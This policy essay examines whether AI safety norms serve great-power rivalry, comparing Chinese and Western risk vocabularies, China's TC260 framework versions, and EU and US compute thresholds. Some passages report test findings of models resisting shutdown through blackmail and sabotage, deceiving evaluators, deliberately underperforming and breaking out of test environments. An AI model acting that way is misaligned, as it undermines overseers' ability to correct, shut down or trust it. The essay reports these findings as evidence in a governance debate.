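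Uneven costs may not always favour the leader. A rule that covers only the most capable models burdens the leading developers first and may give others time to catch up. Conflicting national rules are hardest on companies that operate in many countries. Yao and colleagues cite a forecast by the market-research firm IDC that about 70% of multinationals will have to run separate AI systems in different jurisdictions by 2028. Latecomers can also benefit from safety work they did not pay for. If an American company finds a reliable way to stop models from helping to make biological weapons, people in China are safer too.

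China does not fit the description of a latecomer well. Citing Stanford University's AI Index, Yao and colleagues report that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. According to Zhu and Su, most AI research papers come from China, the United States, the EU and Britain. China is weaker in advanced chips and in rule-making, where some bodies exclude it. Chinese developers should therefore have less trouble with a test requirement that any competent laboratory can meet than with a rule that depends on access to restricted hardware.

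So premise 2 is sound as long as "unevenly" doesn't specify who gains. Many of these texts take for granted who gains, but that depends on how each rule is designed.

### Rivals who disagree with one another

Premise 3 is easy to support for Washington. Guo Chang and Feng Xiaoqing say in *进攻性技术民族主义与特朗普2.0时期的美国对华人工智能战略* (2025) that American containment of China's AI development has entered a new phase. According to Yao and colleagues, the Genesis Mission, an American programme launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, names China as the main strategic competitor.

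Zhu and Su mapped who belongs to the OECD, the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI, and found the G7 members, Australia and India at the centre of all three. China and Russia appeared only as participants in the G20's AI principles. Those principles came from the OECD, whose text, Zhu and Su argue, largely matched an American executive order on AI. On their account, China belonged to the G20 but received a text that its rivals had already shaped.

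The "rivals" are nevertheless less united than the word implies. Yao and Li (2025), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance*, describe developed countries competing with one another for dominance over the safety and development agendas. Qi finds that China and the EU both tend to treat data and ethical risks as serious, while the United States sees less danger in them and prefers voluntary compliance. A European definition may suit Beijing better than an American one on those subjects. Su and Jia warn that a Cold War frame may oversimplify the international environment and leave out everyone except the two great powers.

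A defender can fairly reply that those who define the norms need not be united. A French official who disagrees with Washington still has a vote in the OECD, and a Chinese official does not. This reply makes premise 3 a claim about access more than hostility. It also makes China's complaint similar to that of many countries that have no dispute with the United States.

Rivals may also share an interest in avoiding the same accident. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026), the deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, doubts that China and the United States can easily become partners in AI. But Xiao says they share a responsibility not to become "joint contributors to systemic, or even existential, risk".

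### From rivalry to suspicion

Zhang Dongdong argues that the United States and other Western countries often turn AI safety governance into a tool and a weapon. In Zhang's view, they have carried into AI a way of thinking about security that overemphasises "absolute security". In Chinese diplomatic language, this phrase usually means one state's attempt to make itself completely safe at the expense of others. Zhang says that such thinking puts traditional military security first, relies on alliances and overlooks the legitimate security claims of countries outside them.

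Zhang's charge that safety norms make some countries more secure by making others less safe fits some policies better than others. Export controls on chips are meant to make one side more secure by limiting another. But a norm against releasing models that help people design pathogens protects residents of Shanghai as much as residents of Boston. Zhang supports the charge mostly with evidence about alliances and partnerships, and does not name a safety rule that fits it.

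More generally, premise 4 gives no way of weighing a rule's purpose against its effect on power. Suppose a rule gives the United States 10 units of benefit and China 6. The rule helps both countries when judged by its purpose, but it leaves China 4 units further behind when judged by relative power. If China rejects the rule for that reason, neither country benefits. International relations scholars call this the problem of relative gains. It can block agreements that would benefit everyone, especially when each side judges them by relative power.

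Dong comes close to describing this problem. Experts identify common dangers and sign declarations, and then their countries go back to competing fiercely. Dong blames this on the contest over definitions, and advises governments to stop looking for a single global framework and test different approaches to governance in practice. That is sensible for employment or privacy, where one country's mistake mostly harms its own people. It works less well for a dangerous AI model that anyone can copy, because one careless jurisdiction could expose all the others to it.

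Yao and colleagues offer a better rule for weighing the two. They would set red lines for dangers to human survival and strategic stability, and allow countries to differ on innovation and economic development. Applied to premise 4, this rule would give relative power little weight when a norm addresses a catastrophe that could cross borders, and more weight when it concerns market access or product design. People would still argue about which category a norm belongs in, but the argument would be about the danger, which evidence can bear on.

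The Chinese scholar Xiao Qian advises Washington not to treat every question of AI governance as a matter of technological containment or ideological competition, in *人工智能安全——中美关系不应忽视的合作议题*, an essay on AI safety as a subject for US-China cooperation. Analysts who read every Western safety proposal as a bid for power make the same mistake.

### Does a selfish motive make a risk claim false?

A company may warn about a danger to attract investors, and the danger may still exist. Rejecting a claim because of who gains from it confuses the reasons for making the claim with the evidence for it. Dong argues that people construct AI risk through competing narratives but avoids this error, adding that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality" and that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential.

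Other Chinese authors also distinguish the contest over safety norms from the risks themselves. Yao and colleagues describe governments competing to export their risk categories, yet they treat loss of control and deception by AI systems as real dangers. Among other evidence, they cite tests of American models, including some in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, faced with shutdown, resorted to blackmail in 84% of scenarios, and others in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79% of runs. They do not discount these results on the grounds that the models come from a rival country. The concern also extends beyond academics. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American advocacy group, quotes Xi Jinping calling for measures "to forestall loss of control".

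These tests also show that Dong goes too far in claiming that people now construct risk narratives first and deduce the technical threats afterwards. The claim is partly right, because researchers would probably not have built a shutdown test unless they already worried that a model might resist. But their worry did not determine the result, since a model could have accepted shutdown every time. A researcher in Beijing can also run a similar test on a Chinese model.

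Motive matters when outsiders cannot check a claim. If a company reports a danger that only its own staff can observe, and proposes a remedy that only it can supply, a foreign regulator has good reason to ask for more evidence. The regulator should ask for less when independent laboratories can repeat the test. Motives are also often hard to read. A laboratory that publishes an alarming result about its own model may be admitting a fault against its own interest, or it may be advertising how powerful the model is. Repeating the test could settle whether the behaviour occurs, even if Chinese and Western critics never agree on the motive.

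The best version of the argument is therefore that the motive behind a claim should determine how carefully it is checked, but people with the relevant skills still have to examine the risk.

### Could Western conduct refute the argument?

Zhu and Su explain both Washington's initial refusal to join the Global Partnership on AI and its later decision to join as ways of pursuing power. White House officials at first objected that the body's rules would be too cautious and would hinder technology, a refusal that, on this account, protected American industry. Zhu and Su say Washington later joined because it might otherwise have lost its leadership over AI rules among Western countries, and because membership allowed it to misrepresent how China uses AI. Both explanations may be right. But if joining and refusing both count as the pursuit of power, neither choice can serve as evidence that Washington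 was pursuing it.

The first AI safety summit raises the same problem. In October 2023, weeks before it took place, Lu and colleagues treated it as part of a British effort to win discourse power over AI rules. They argued that Britain and other Western countries wanted to keep the leading role among a few developed states. Yet China took part in the summit and signed the Bletchley declaration. Britain may have gained influence as host by having a rival sign, but that is different from keeping control within a small group. Zhang Dongdong, who also criticized Western security thinking, wrote in 2024 that the declaration reflected an unprecedented degree of consensus and urged countries to build on it.

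Washington's change of course since 2025 is a harder test of this argument. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo's *从技术到权力* (2026) cites research that found American AI strategy becoming more confrontational under Trump's second term while its ideas about governance faded. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue's *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (2025) describes the same policy as putting innovation first, minimizing regulation, dropping ethics and using sanctions more systematically. If safety norms had been one of Washington's main tools against China, a more hostile administration should have promoted them more strongly. It relied instead on other means, such as technology alliances and export controls on chips.

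Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that a state may use norms in one period and drop them in another, as it may with tariffs, and that Europe has kept its AI law. They can also point out that a government which expects to win a race has little use for rules that slow its own companies. These replies are consistent with the general claim that the United States pursues power, but they also imply that rivalry alone does not predict whether a state will support safety norms. Something else, perhaps including real concern about safety, must help explain why the Biden administration supported them.

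The argument can still be tested if its supporters say in advance what a state seeking power would not do. Such a state should be reluctant to accept a rule that burdens its own leading companies more than their Chinese competitors, or to let outsiders vote on changes to a definition it wrote. The argument would be much weaker if Western governments did these things repeatedly, and stronger if they exempted their own companies whenever a rule began to hurt them. Supporters would have to apply the same standard to Beijing, since Yao and colleagues attribute to both powers a strategy of defining categories at home and then exporting them, and Lu and colleagues openly urge China to seek the leading role in writing the rules.

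### Biased rules and sound rules with unequal costs

Premise 4 alone does not distinguish a biased rule from a sound rule that burdens some countries more, because both change relative power. For example, a maritime safety code that requires lifeboats costs shipowners in poor countries a larger share of their income than those in rich countries, but passengers on every ship need lifeboats. If the code also required owners to buy the boats from the country that wrote it, that requirement would add expense without making passengers safer.

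The same distinction applies to AI. A rule might require developers to test whether a model can help somebody design a dangerous pathogen. Under one version, any laboratory that follows a published method and passes an audit could run the test. Under another, only laboratories in the countries that drafted the rule could. If the laboratories are equally competent, both versions give the same protection, and the restriction on location only shifts money and influence to the drafters. An analyst can therefore look for an alternative that protects people equally well and burdens latecomers less, and see whether the drafters accept it. If they refuse and cannot explain what safety would be lost, bias is the likely explanation.

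This is harder than asking who gains, because it requires technical knowledge of the risk and the proposed test, and reasonable people may disagree about whether two versions protect equally well. The drafters might say, for example, that a foreign laboratory could leak the details of a dangerous experiment. Sometimes they will be right, and the critic can then ask whether tighter security at the laboratory would solve the problem.

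If a rule is sound but expensive to follow, helping developers comply is better than weakening it. Yao and colleagues describe evaluation systems, risk frameworks and incident-reporting systems as possible public goods for global governance, partly because they are less politically sensitive than most other subjects. They also recommend that countries cooperate on shared evaluation tools and data formats even while they compete elsewhere. If the $2 million test suite were free to use, the smaller developer would still have to pay for staff and computing time, but not for developing the tests.

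Shared testing tools would not end the contest over discourse power, because somebody would still have to decide what the tests measure and when to change them. A latecomer that receives the tools without a say in those decisions saves money but still depends on the people making the decisions. Unequal cost and unequal influence are separate grievances, and fixing one may not fix the other.

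## Disputes over what "safety" and "risk" mean

A committee must agree on what counts as safety before it can decide what a safety test should measure, but Chinese and English divide the subject differently. English speakers generally use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against enemies. Chinese speakers use *anquan* (安全) for both. The word applies to seat belts and bank vaults, and it appears in the name of the Ministry of State Security.

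### One Chinese word and two English ones

The standards committee TC260 translates the title of its list of AI risks as "AI Safety Governance Framework", but others have translated it differently. When the first version came out in September 2024, the state newspaper China Daily (2024) described it as a framework on "artificial intelligence security". DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a notice from a legal information service, has "safety" in the headline and "Security" in the first sentence. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body, led the launch of a set of industry commitments. Their Chinese title contains *anquan* once, while the English title printed by the technology site IT之家 has "Security and Safety".

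These choices can affect who reads the Chinese texts abroad, although they did not change what the texts recommend. A researcher who studies how models behave may skip a "security" framework, and a defence official may skip a "safety" one.

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on governing AI safety, compares AI *anquan* ("safety" or "security") with the older fields of network and data *anquan*. In Chinese, AI safety therefore looks like the newest branch of a subject that regulators have overseen for years, which helps explain why a cybersecurity committee writes China's best-known list of AI risks.

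Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for AI safety, which deals with models that go wrong by themselves, and AI security, which deals with models that attackers turn against their users. Different specialists work on those two problems. If a Chinese official offers to cooperate on AI *anquan*, an American listener can't tell from the word alone whether the official means unreliable models, hackers or both.

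The single word also has an advantage. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has one entry for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that misread an instruction or pursue the wrong goal. The entry gives three possible causes: limits in the agent's design, a change in its surroundings and malicious interference. A power grid operator needs protection from all three, and may not know at first which one has occurred.

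Even careful translators switch between "safety" and "security" when translating *anquan*. In a single paragraph on Western policy, the English edition of the Fudan report by Yao and colleagues, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), describes Western countries as playing down "AI safety" and the G7 as moving away from a "security-centered narrative". The Chinese edition uses *anquan* in both places. A reader of the English could easily think the sentences describe two different policies.

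### Three versions of China's framework

TC260 has issued a new version of the Framework every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates keep the Cyberspace Administration influential in AI policy.

| Version | Released | How TC260 sorts the risks | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Inherent risks; application risks in the network, real-world, cognitive and ethical domains | First version |
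| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Inherent, application and derivative risks | A finer classification, principles for grading risks, principles for trustworthy AI |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | The same three classes | Separate entries for agents and for embodied AI, such as robots |

Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks come from mistakes and abuse when people use AI. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

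SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, finds that the second version kept the overall layout of the first and added detail. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says version 2.0 extended the list of risks to employment and ethics, in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). But version 1.0 already had an ethical domain, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. Version 2.0 seems mainly to have moved such harms into a separate category.

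The treatment of agents in version 3.0 is a larger change. Wen explains that regulators used to deal with physical events that people then carried onto the internet, whereas an agent's online actions can now have physical effects. The appendix on managing agents takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, more than the other two appendices combined.

Among the inherent risks in Version 3.0, TC260 also lists models that obtain system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A text box that credits industry reports describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse in tests, or broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems. Loss of control therefore appears twice in the classification, as a flaw that engineers can look for in a model and as a possible consequence for society.

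In July 2026 Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", in the English that MIRI quotes, to keep AI always under human control. Two months later, the fifth principle of version 3.0 listed the same four items in the same order, with the same aim. Xi probably supplied this new wording but not the concern about losing control of AI, since ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) traces the Framework's attention to that risk back to 2024.

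### Which harms make the list

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for four kinds of harm: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The list is short partly because it concerns one company's most capable models, while TC260's has to cover every kind of AI in a country. Both lists include cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

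Chinese scholars use these categories too. After talks with Brookings and others in Munich in February 2026, Tsinghua's CISS published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection of papers on how terrorists and criminal groups might misuse AI. Yao and colleagues go further than OpenAI by counting the emergence of consciousness in an AI system among possible "black swan" events, alongside loss of control and deception.

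The lists differ most on political content. TC260 names "illegal information" as a possible result of both attacks on a model and bad training data. That phrase has a broad meaning in Chinese law. The interim rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, endangers national security or harms the country's image. A chatbot that argued for ending one-party rule would be unsafe under those rules, but would not obviously fall under any of OpenAI's four headings.

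OpenAI's "harmful manipulation" is the closest match to the Chinese content rules, but it refers to a way of influencing people, whereas the Chinese rules forbid certain subjects and opinions even when a model's wording is mild. AI *anquan* also covers hijacked robots and models that resist shutdown, so it means more than censorship. Foreign evaluators therefore have to ask which of these risks a Chinese colleague is talking about.

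Chinese diplomatic texts also describe unequal access to AI as a harm in itself. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that closer partnerships could help prevent "historical injustice in AI" (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). Yao and colleagues call the "intelligence divide" a new structural inequality. They argue that without cooperation, developing countries could long remain suppliers of data, buyers of products and followers of other people's rules.

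This kind of harm comes from not having a model, so it can call for the opposite remedy. Delaying or restricting a release may lower the risk of a catastrophe, but it also prolongs unequal access. A government has to weigh these two effects against each other only if it counts unequal access as a harm.

Whether unequal access to AI is a risk or just an unfair distribution of benefits depends partly on what the AI is used for. In cybersecurity it can be a risk in the ordinary sense, because a country without good AI tools may be unable to defend its hospitals against attackers who have them. TC260 similarly notes that uneven AI development upsets the balance of capabilities in cyberspace. The case is weaker for a country that only lacks a good translation model. That country is missing something valuable, but calling the loss a safety risk puts it in the same category as an engineered pandemic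 and makes the category less useful for setting priorities.

The lists may also differ because developers in the two countries have had different experiences. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the type of risk American companies were debating. Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. But Chinese officials don't dismiss all of them. TC260's text box treats reports about shutdown and deception as a reason for concern, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found Chinese policymakers preparing for some of the same risks Anthropic's researchers had raised.

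### The same release in two vocabularies

Anthropic's Claude Mythos shows how much word choice can matter. In 2026, under Project Glasswing, the company let selected organisations use a preview of the model to look for flaws in important software. According to Yao and colleagues, the model found more than 10,000 high-risk vulnerabilities in the first month of closed testing.

Under OpenAI's categories, this would be a cyber-offence risk, because criminals or a hostile state might obtain a tool that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them. Limiting access is then a safety measure, because it gives defenders time to fix them before attackers have a similar tool. The important questions are how much the model would help an attacker and how well its safeguards resist abuse.

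In Chinese terms, the release is a matter of *anquan* for the state as well as for software users. Yao and colleagues warn that if the technology became public or fell into the wrong hands, the flaws could paralyse critical infrastructure and shake the social order and the foundations of national development. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese authorities see closed American models such as Mythos as a risk to national security. Version 3.0 lists secret rules and the difficulty of outside checks among the weaknesses of closed models, which may be one reason. On this view, limiting access is part of the danger, because a foreign company knows about flaws in software that China uses and decides who gets help fixing them.

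Both descriptions can be accurate, but they differ on who is in danger and whether the restriction protects them. Neither settles whether access should be limited. Yao and colleagues fear the technology becoming public, which is an argument for keeping access limited. The Straits Times notes that Chinese developers promote open-weight models, which anyone can download, partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence. But TC260 points out that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot repair every copy.

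The remaining practical question is whether wider access would help defenders more than attackers. Investigators could study how quickly organisations outside Project Glasswing received reports of the flaws and fixed them. The Chinese objection would be much weaker if these organisations got the fixes as soon as the participants did, and hard to dismiss if they waited months.

### The renamed institutes and the weaker summits

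In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*AI Governance Handbook*). The British change is hard to see in Chinese, where *anquan* is an ordinary translation of both "safety" and "security". Yao and colleagues focus on the institutes' work, which they think shifted from building guardrails for the technology to setting technical standards and guarding against risks from international competition.

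That fits the American institute better than the British one. The American institute's new name mentions standards, and its tasks include assessing AI systems from rival countries. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The British government said its institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would leave out bias and freedom of speech. This narrowed the British institute's subject, but its remaining work still consisted largely of looking for ways models could cause catastrophic harm.

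Yao and colleagues also cite the summits in Paris and New Delhi, and a June 2025 G7 statement on AI and prosperity, as signs that the United States and other Western countries were playing down safety. But India hosted one of the summits, and China signed the Paris declaration while Britain and the United States declined to. Britain said it refused partly because the text did not deal adequately with national security. So it is hard to blame the weaker emphasis on safety on the West alone, especially as Chinese diplomats had been asking for more attention to development.

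The report's tone also varies. Yao and colleagues describe Western governments' declining emphasis on safety as a dilution, but their opening summary presents a similar shift around the world as a "new stage" in which development and *anquan* receive equal weight.

### "Overstretching" and "AI hegemony"

In the same Shanghai speech, on 17 July 2026, Xi asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI and "placing one's own security above that of other countries". Ng and Chan call this a longstanding Chinese complaint, that governments label ordinary trade or technology a security matter in order to restrict it. They discuss it in the context of American-led restrictions that have kept advanced technology from China. The usual Chinese term for the practice, *fan anquanhua* (泛安全化), contains the same *anquan* as the Framework's title. Because *anquan* means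 both "safety" and "security", praising AI safety while objecting to too much security can seem contradictory in Chinese in a way that it does not in English.

A critic of a safety restriction has to show that the danger is absent or too small to justify it. This is easier for a ban on a consumer product than for controls on the chips used to train the most capable models, which have military as well as commercial uses. The criticism is also strongest when the government imposing the restriction won't say what evidence would lead it to lift it.

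China's own documents stretch the concept too. In version 3.0, TC260's list of supply-chain risks includes "certain countries" using technological monopoly and export controls to create barriers to development and maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain. Sudden shortages of chips, software or services can leave important systems without repairs, which is arguably a safety problem. But an export control does not make an existing model more likely to deceive its users or help a terrorist, and much of the harm in this entry is to China's development. TC260 has therefore labelled a trade dispute a matter of *anquan*, much as Xi accuses others of doing.

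On 27 July, ten days after the speech, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism". *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism'* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, says senior American officials had warned that Chinese AI companies could face investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions for copying American models through distillation. Distillation is a common technique in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. American officials said they objected only to extraction on a scale that amounted to theft of intellectual property. The ministry replied that the threats had no factual or legal basis.

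Caixin's *Business Brief (July 28): China Condemns Proposed U.S. AI Sanctions as 'Hegemony'* (2026) translates the phrase as "AI hegemony" and adds that the ministry accused Washington of double standards. The English versions differ slightly, since hegemony (*baquan*) is a position of domination and hegemonism (*baquan zhuyi*) is a policy of seeking or using it. Either word shifts attention from what a Chinese company did to whether Washington has any right to punish it.

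The dispute centred on Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released during the Shanghai conference and said would be the world's largest open-source model. Supporters of China's open models see such releases as a way to spread access to AI, but the American officials thought this one might contain stolen work. "Theft" is as much a choice of words as "hegemonism", because it describes as criminal some instances of a technique that most developers use. Evidence could settle part of the argument. Records of unusually heavy use of an American model by accounts linked to Moonshot would support the accusation, although lawyers could still disagree about whether the conduct was illegal. Evidence of copying would not show whether sanctions were a proportionate response, so the ministry's complaint about American power would still deserve an answer.

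### When a new term changes a duty

One way to test whether a change of wording matters is to ask if anyone would have to act differently under the old term. Chinese developers would have the same instructions if TC260 had called its document a "security" framework in English. But if Chinese regulators removed political content from the meaning of "illegal information", companies could stop filtering much of what they now filter.

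Version 3.0 is not mandatory, but Wen argues that it will still affect companies. In the Chinese interview, carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and adds that companies therefore have to meet it themselves first. China Daily's English excerpts state that regulators "may follow this guideline" but omit the remark about what companies have to do. Someone reading only the English excerpts could take the document for advice, whereas the Chinese interview would probably lead a compliance manager to start making changes.

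Recommendations can also become firmer over time. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state broadcaster's report on the new version, Tang Ning of an industry alliance describes how users and security companies could jointly develop group standards, then industry standards and eventually national ones. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under the Cyberspace Administration, says that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. These gaps suggest where new requirements may appear. By contrast, version 3.0 mentions "catastrophic risks" from AI in its general principles only as a topic for research on shared rules, which imposes no specific requirement on developers.

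Renaming an institute creates no duty for companies that were already submitting their models voluntarily, but it can change what the staff test and which results their government wants. Calling distillation "theft" would have a much more direct effect if Washington used the label to justify sanctions, since banks and suppliers would then have to stop dealing with the sanctioned company. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's accusation of "hegemonism" imposes no duties on American companies by itself, but the same statement threatened "all necessary measures" if the United States caused real harm to Chinese interests, and those measures could impose them.

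## Compute thresholds and the definition of a frontier model

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform while a model learns. A law with a compute threshold puts extra duties on the developer of any model whose training compute exceeds a stated amount. European and American lawmakers have used such thresholds to separate frontier models from the rest. Because the thresholds are public, outsiders can work out roughly which companies they affect, which makes them useful for testing the claim that safety norms protect the states and companies already in the lead.

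### Calculating training compute

Compute thresholds are measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. They apply to the total used to train a model, regardless of the computer's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. Even careful writers confuse the total with speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024) and Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) both give the American threshold as a number of operations "per second".

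For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes roughly four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the formula counts only those.

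The Chinese company DeepSeek published the necessary figures for DeepSeek-V3 in a technical report in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of the American figure of 10^26. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give 6.0 × 10^25, well above the EU's threshold.

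A second method multiplies the number of chips by their running time and their actual speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, suggests comparing the two methods to check what a developer declares. DeepSeek reported about 2.7 million chip-hours for the main training run. For the methods to agree, each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of its advertised peak at 16-bit precision. That rate is plausible, so DeepSeek's figures are at least consistent with one another.

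DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, are now historical cases. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The size of a 2026 model such as Kimi K3 is therefore not enough to tell whether it passed a threshold. A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. Some of them are probably Chinese, since the best Chinese models are now close to the best American ones.

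### The legal thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 and a training cost of at least $100 million | Safety plans and a duty of reasonable care | Vetoed in September 2024 |
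| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Published information on new models, incident reports | In effect since January 2026 |

The EU's threshold creates a presumption that a developer can try to rebut. The law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that lawmakers did not change the threshold when they revised the Act in July 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. At the same time, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also impose them on a model below the threshold because of that model's capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

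The Commission can now enforce these duties by inspecting models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions.

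The Commission also uses a much lower figure, 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Models in that wider class carry lighter duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. DeepSeek-V3 was far above this figure, so a model of its size can avoid the extra duties in Europe but still be covered by the Act.

The American thresholds were aimed more at future models. When *The Role of Compute Thresholds* was published, no known model had passed 10^26, which was roughly five times the compute the paper gives for GPT-4. Under SB 53, any developer that passes 10^26 must publish information about a new model, but only one with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

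### What counts towards the total

Even after setting a compute threshold, regulators have to decide which computation counts toward it. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The EU counts all computation meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model).

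Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should count toward the compute threshold. Developers often restart failed runs from an earlier point, and it is unclear whether the repeated work should count twice. It is also unclear whether to include an experimental method that used a great deal of compute but improved nothing. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions.

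The way regulators count compute could matter a great deal for distilled models. Suppose a "teacher" model with 200 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of text to train a smaller model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this requires about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eighth of DeepSeek-V3's total. If a regulator also counted the compute used to train the teacher, the smaller model might cross the threshold immediately, and its developer might have no way of knowing how much compute that was.

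The choice of rules for counting compute would matter a great deal in China after the American accusations over Kimi K3, though few people outside the field would notice it. An analyst worried about discourse power might learn more from these rules than from the choice between a threshold of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

### How a threshold could protect incumbents

Critics of thresholds apply the argument about fixed compliance costs to followers that grow large enough to cross one. The figures in this table are invented, based on the assumption that the duties above 10^25 cost every developer $10 million a year.

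| Invented example | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: training compute | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Year 1: training budget | $500 million | $40 million |
| Year 1: compliance cost | $10 million (2%) | None |
| Year 2: training compute | 2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Year 2: training budget | $1 billion | $80 million |
| Year 2: compliance cost | $10 million (1%) | $10 million (12.5%) |

The compute threshold helps the follower in the first year, but in the second year the same rule costs the follower a far larger share of its budget than it costs the leader.

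The EU's penalties have a similar effect. The maximum fine is never less than €15 million, so any company with a turnover below €500 million risks losing a larger share of its turnover than Google would.

Leading laboratories may also supply the tests. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and in practice the most advanced laboratories do much to determine that state of the art. Until formal standards exist, a developer can follow an approved code of practice. One that prefers its own methods has to show the Commission that they are adequate, which is harder for a company with few specialists and no office in Brussels. But a published code saves less advanced developers from having to invent tests. Under the Act, the code's performance indicators and reporting commitments should also reflect differences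 in size and capacity.

Open models are a better example for critics. The Act exempts developers from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free licence with public parameters, but not if the model carries systemic risk. The developer must then track serious incidents involving copies that strangers run on their own machines, which is harder than tracking incidents with a model kept on its own servers. Chinese developers rely heavily on open release, so this burden may fall on them more often, but it also affects American developers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, was among the first that experts estimated to be above 10^25.

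Most of the material for the argument that compute thresholds protect incumbents comes from Chen Bing and Dong Siyan, competition lawyers at Nankai University. In *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设* (2025), a study of competition among large general-purpose models, they warn that excessive regulation raises compliance costs and weakens innovation, and that "static rules" could hold the industry back. They also write that the EU's risk categories and American standards on algorithmic transparency have become the world's mainstream frameworks, and they want China to have more discourse power over AI rules. But they don't mention compute thresholds, so the claim about thresholds extends their argument.

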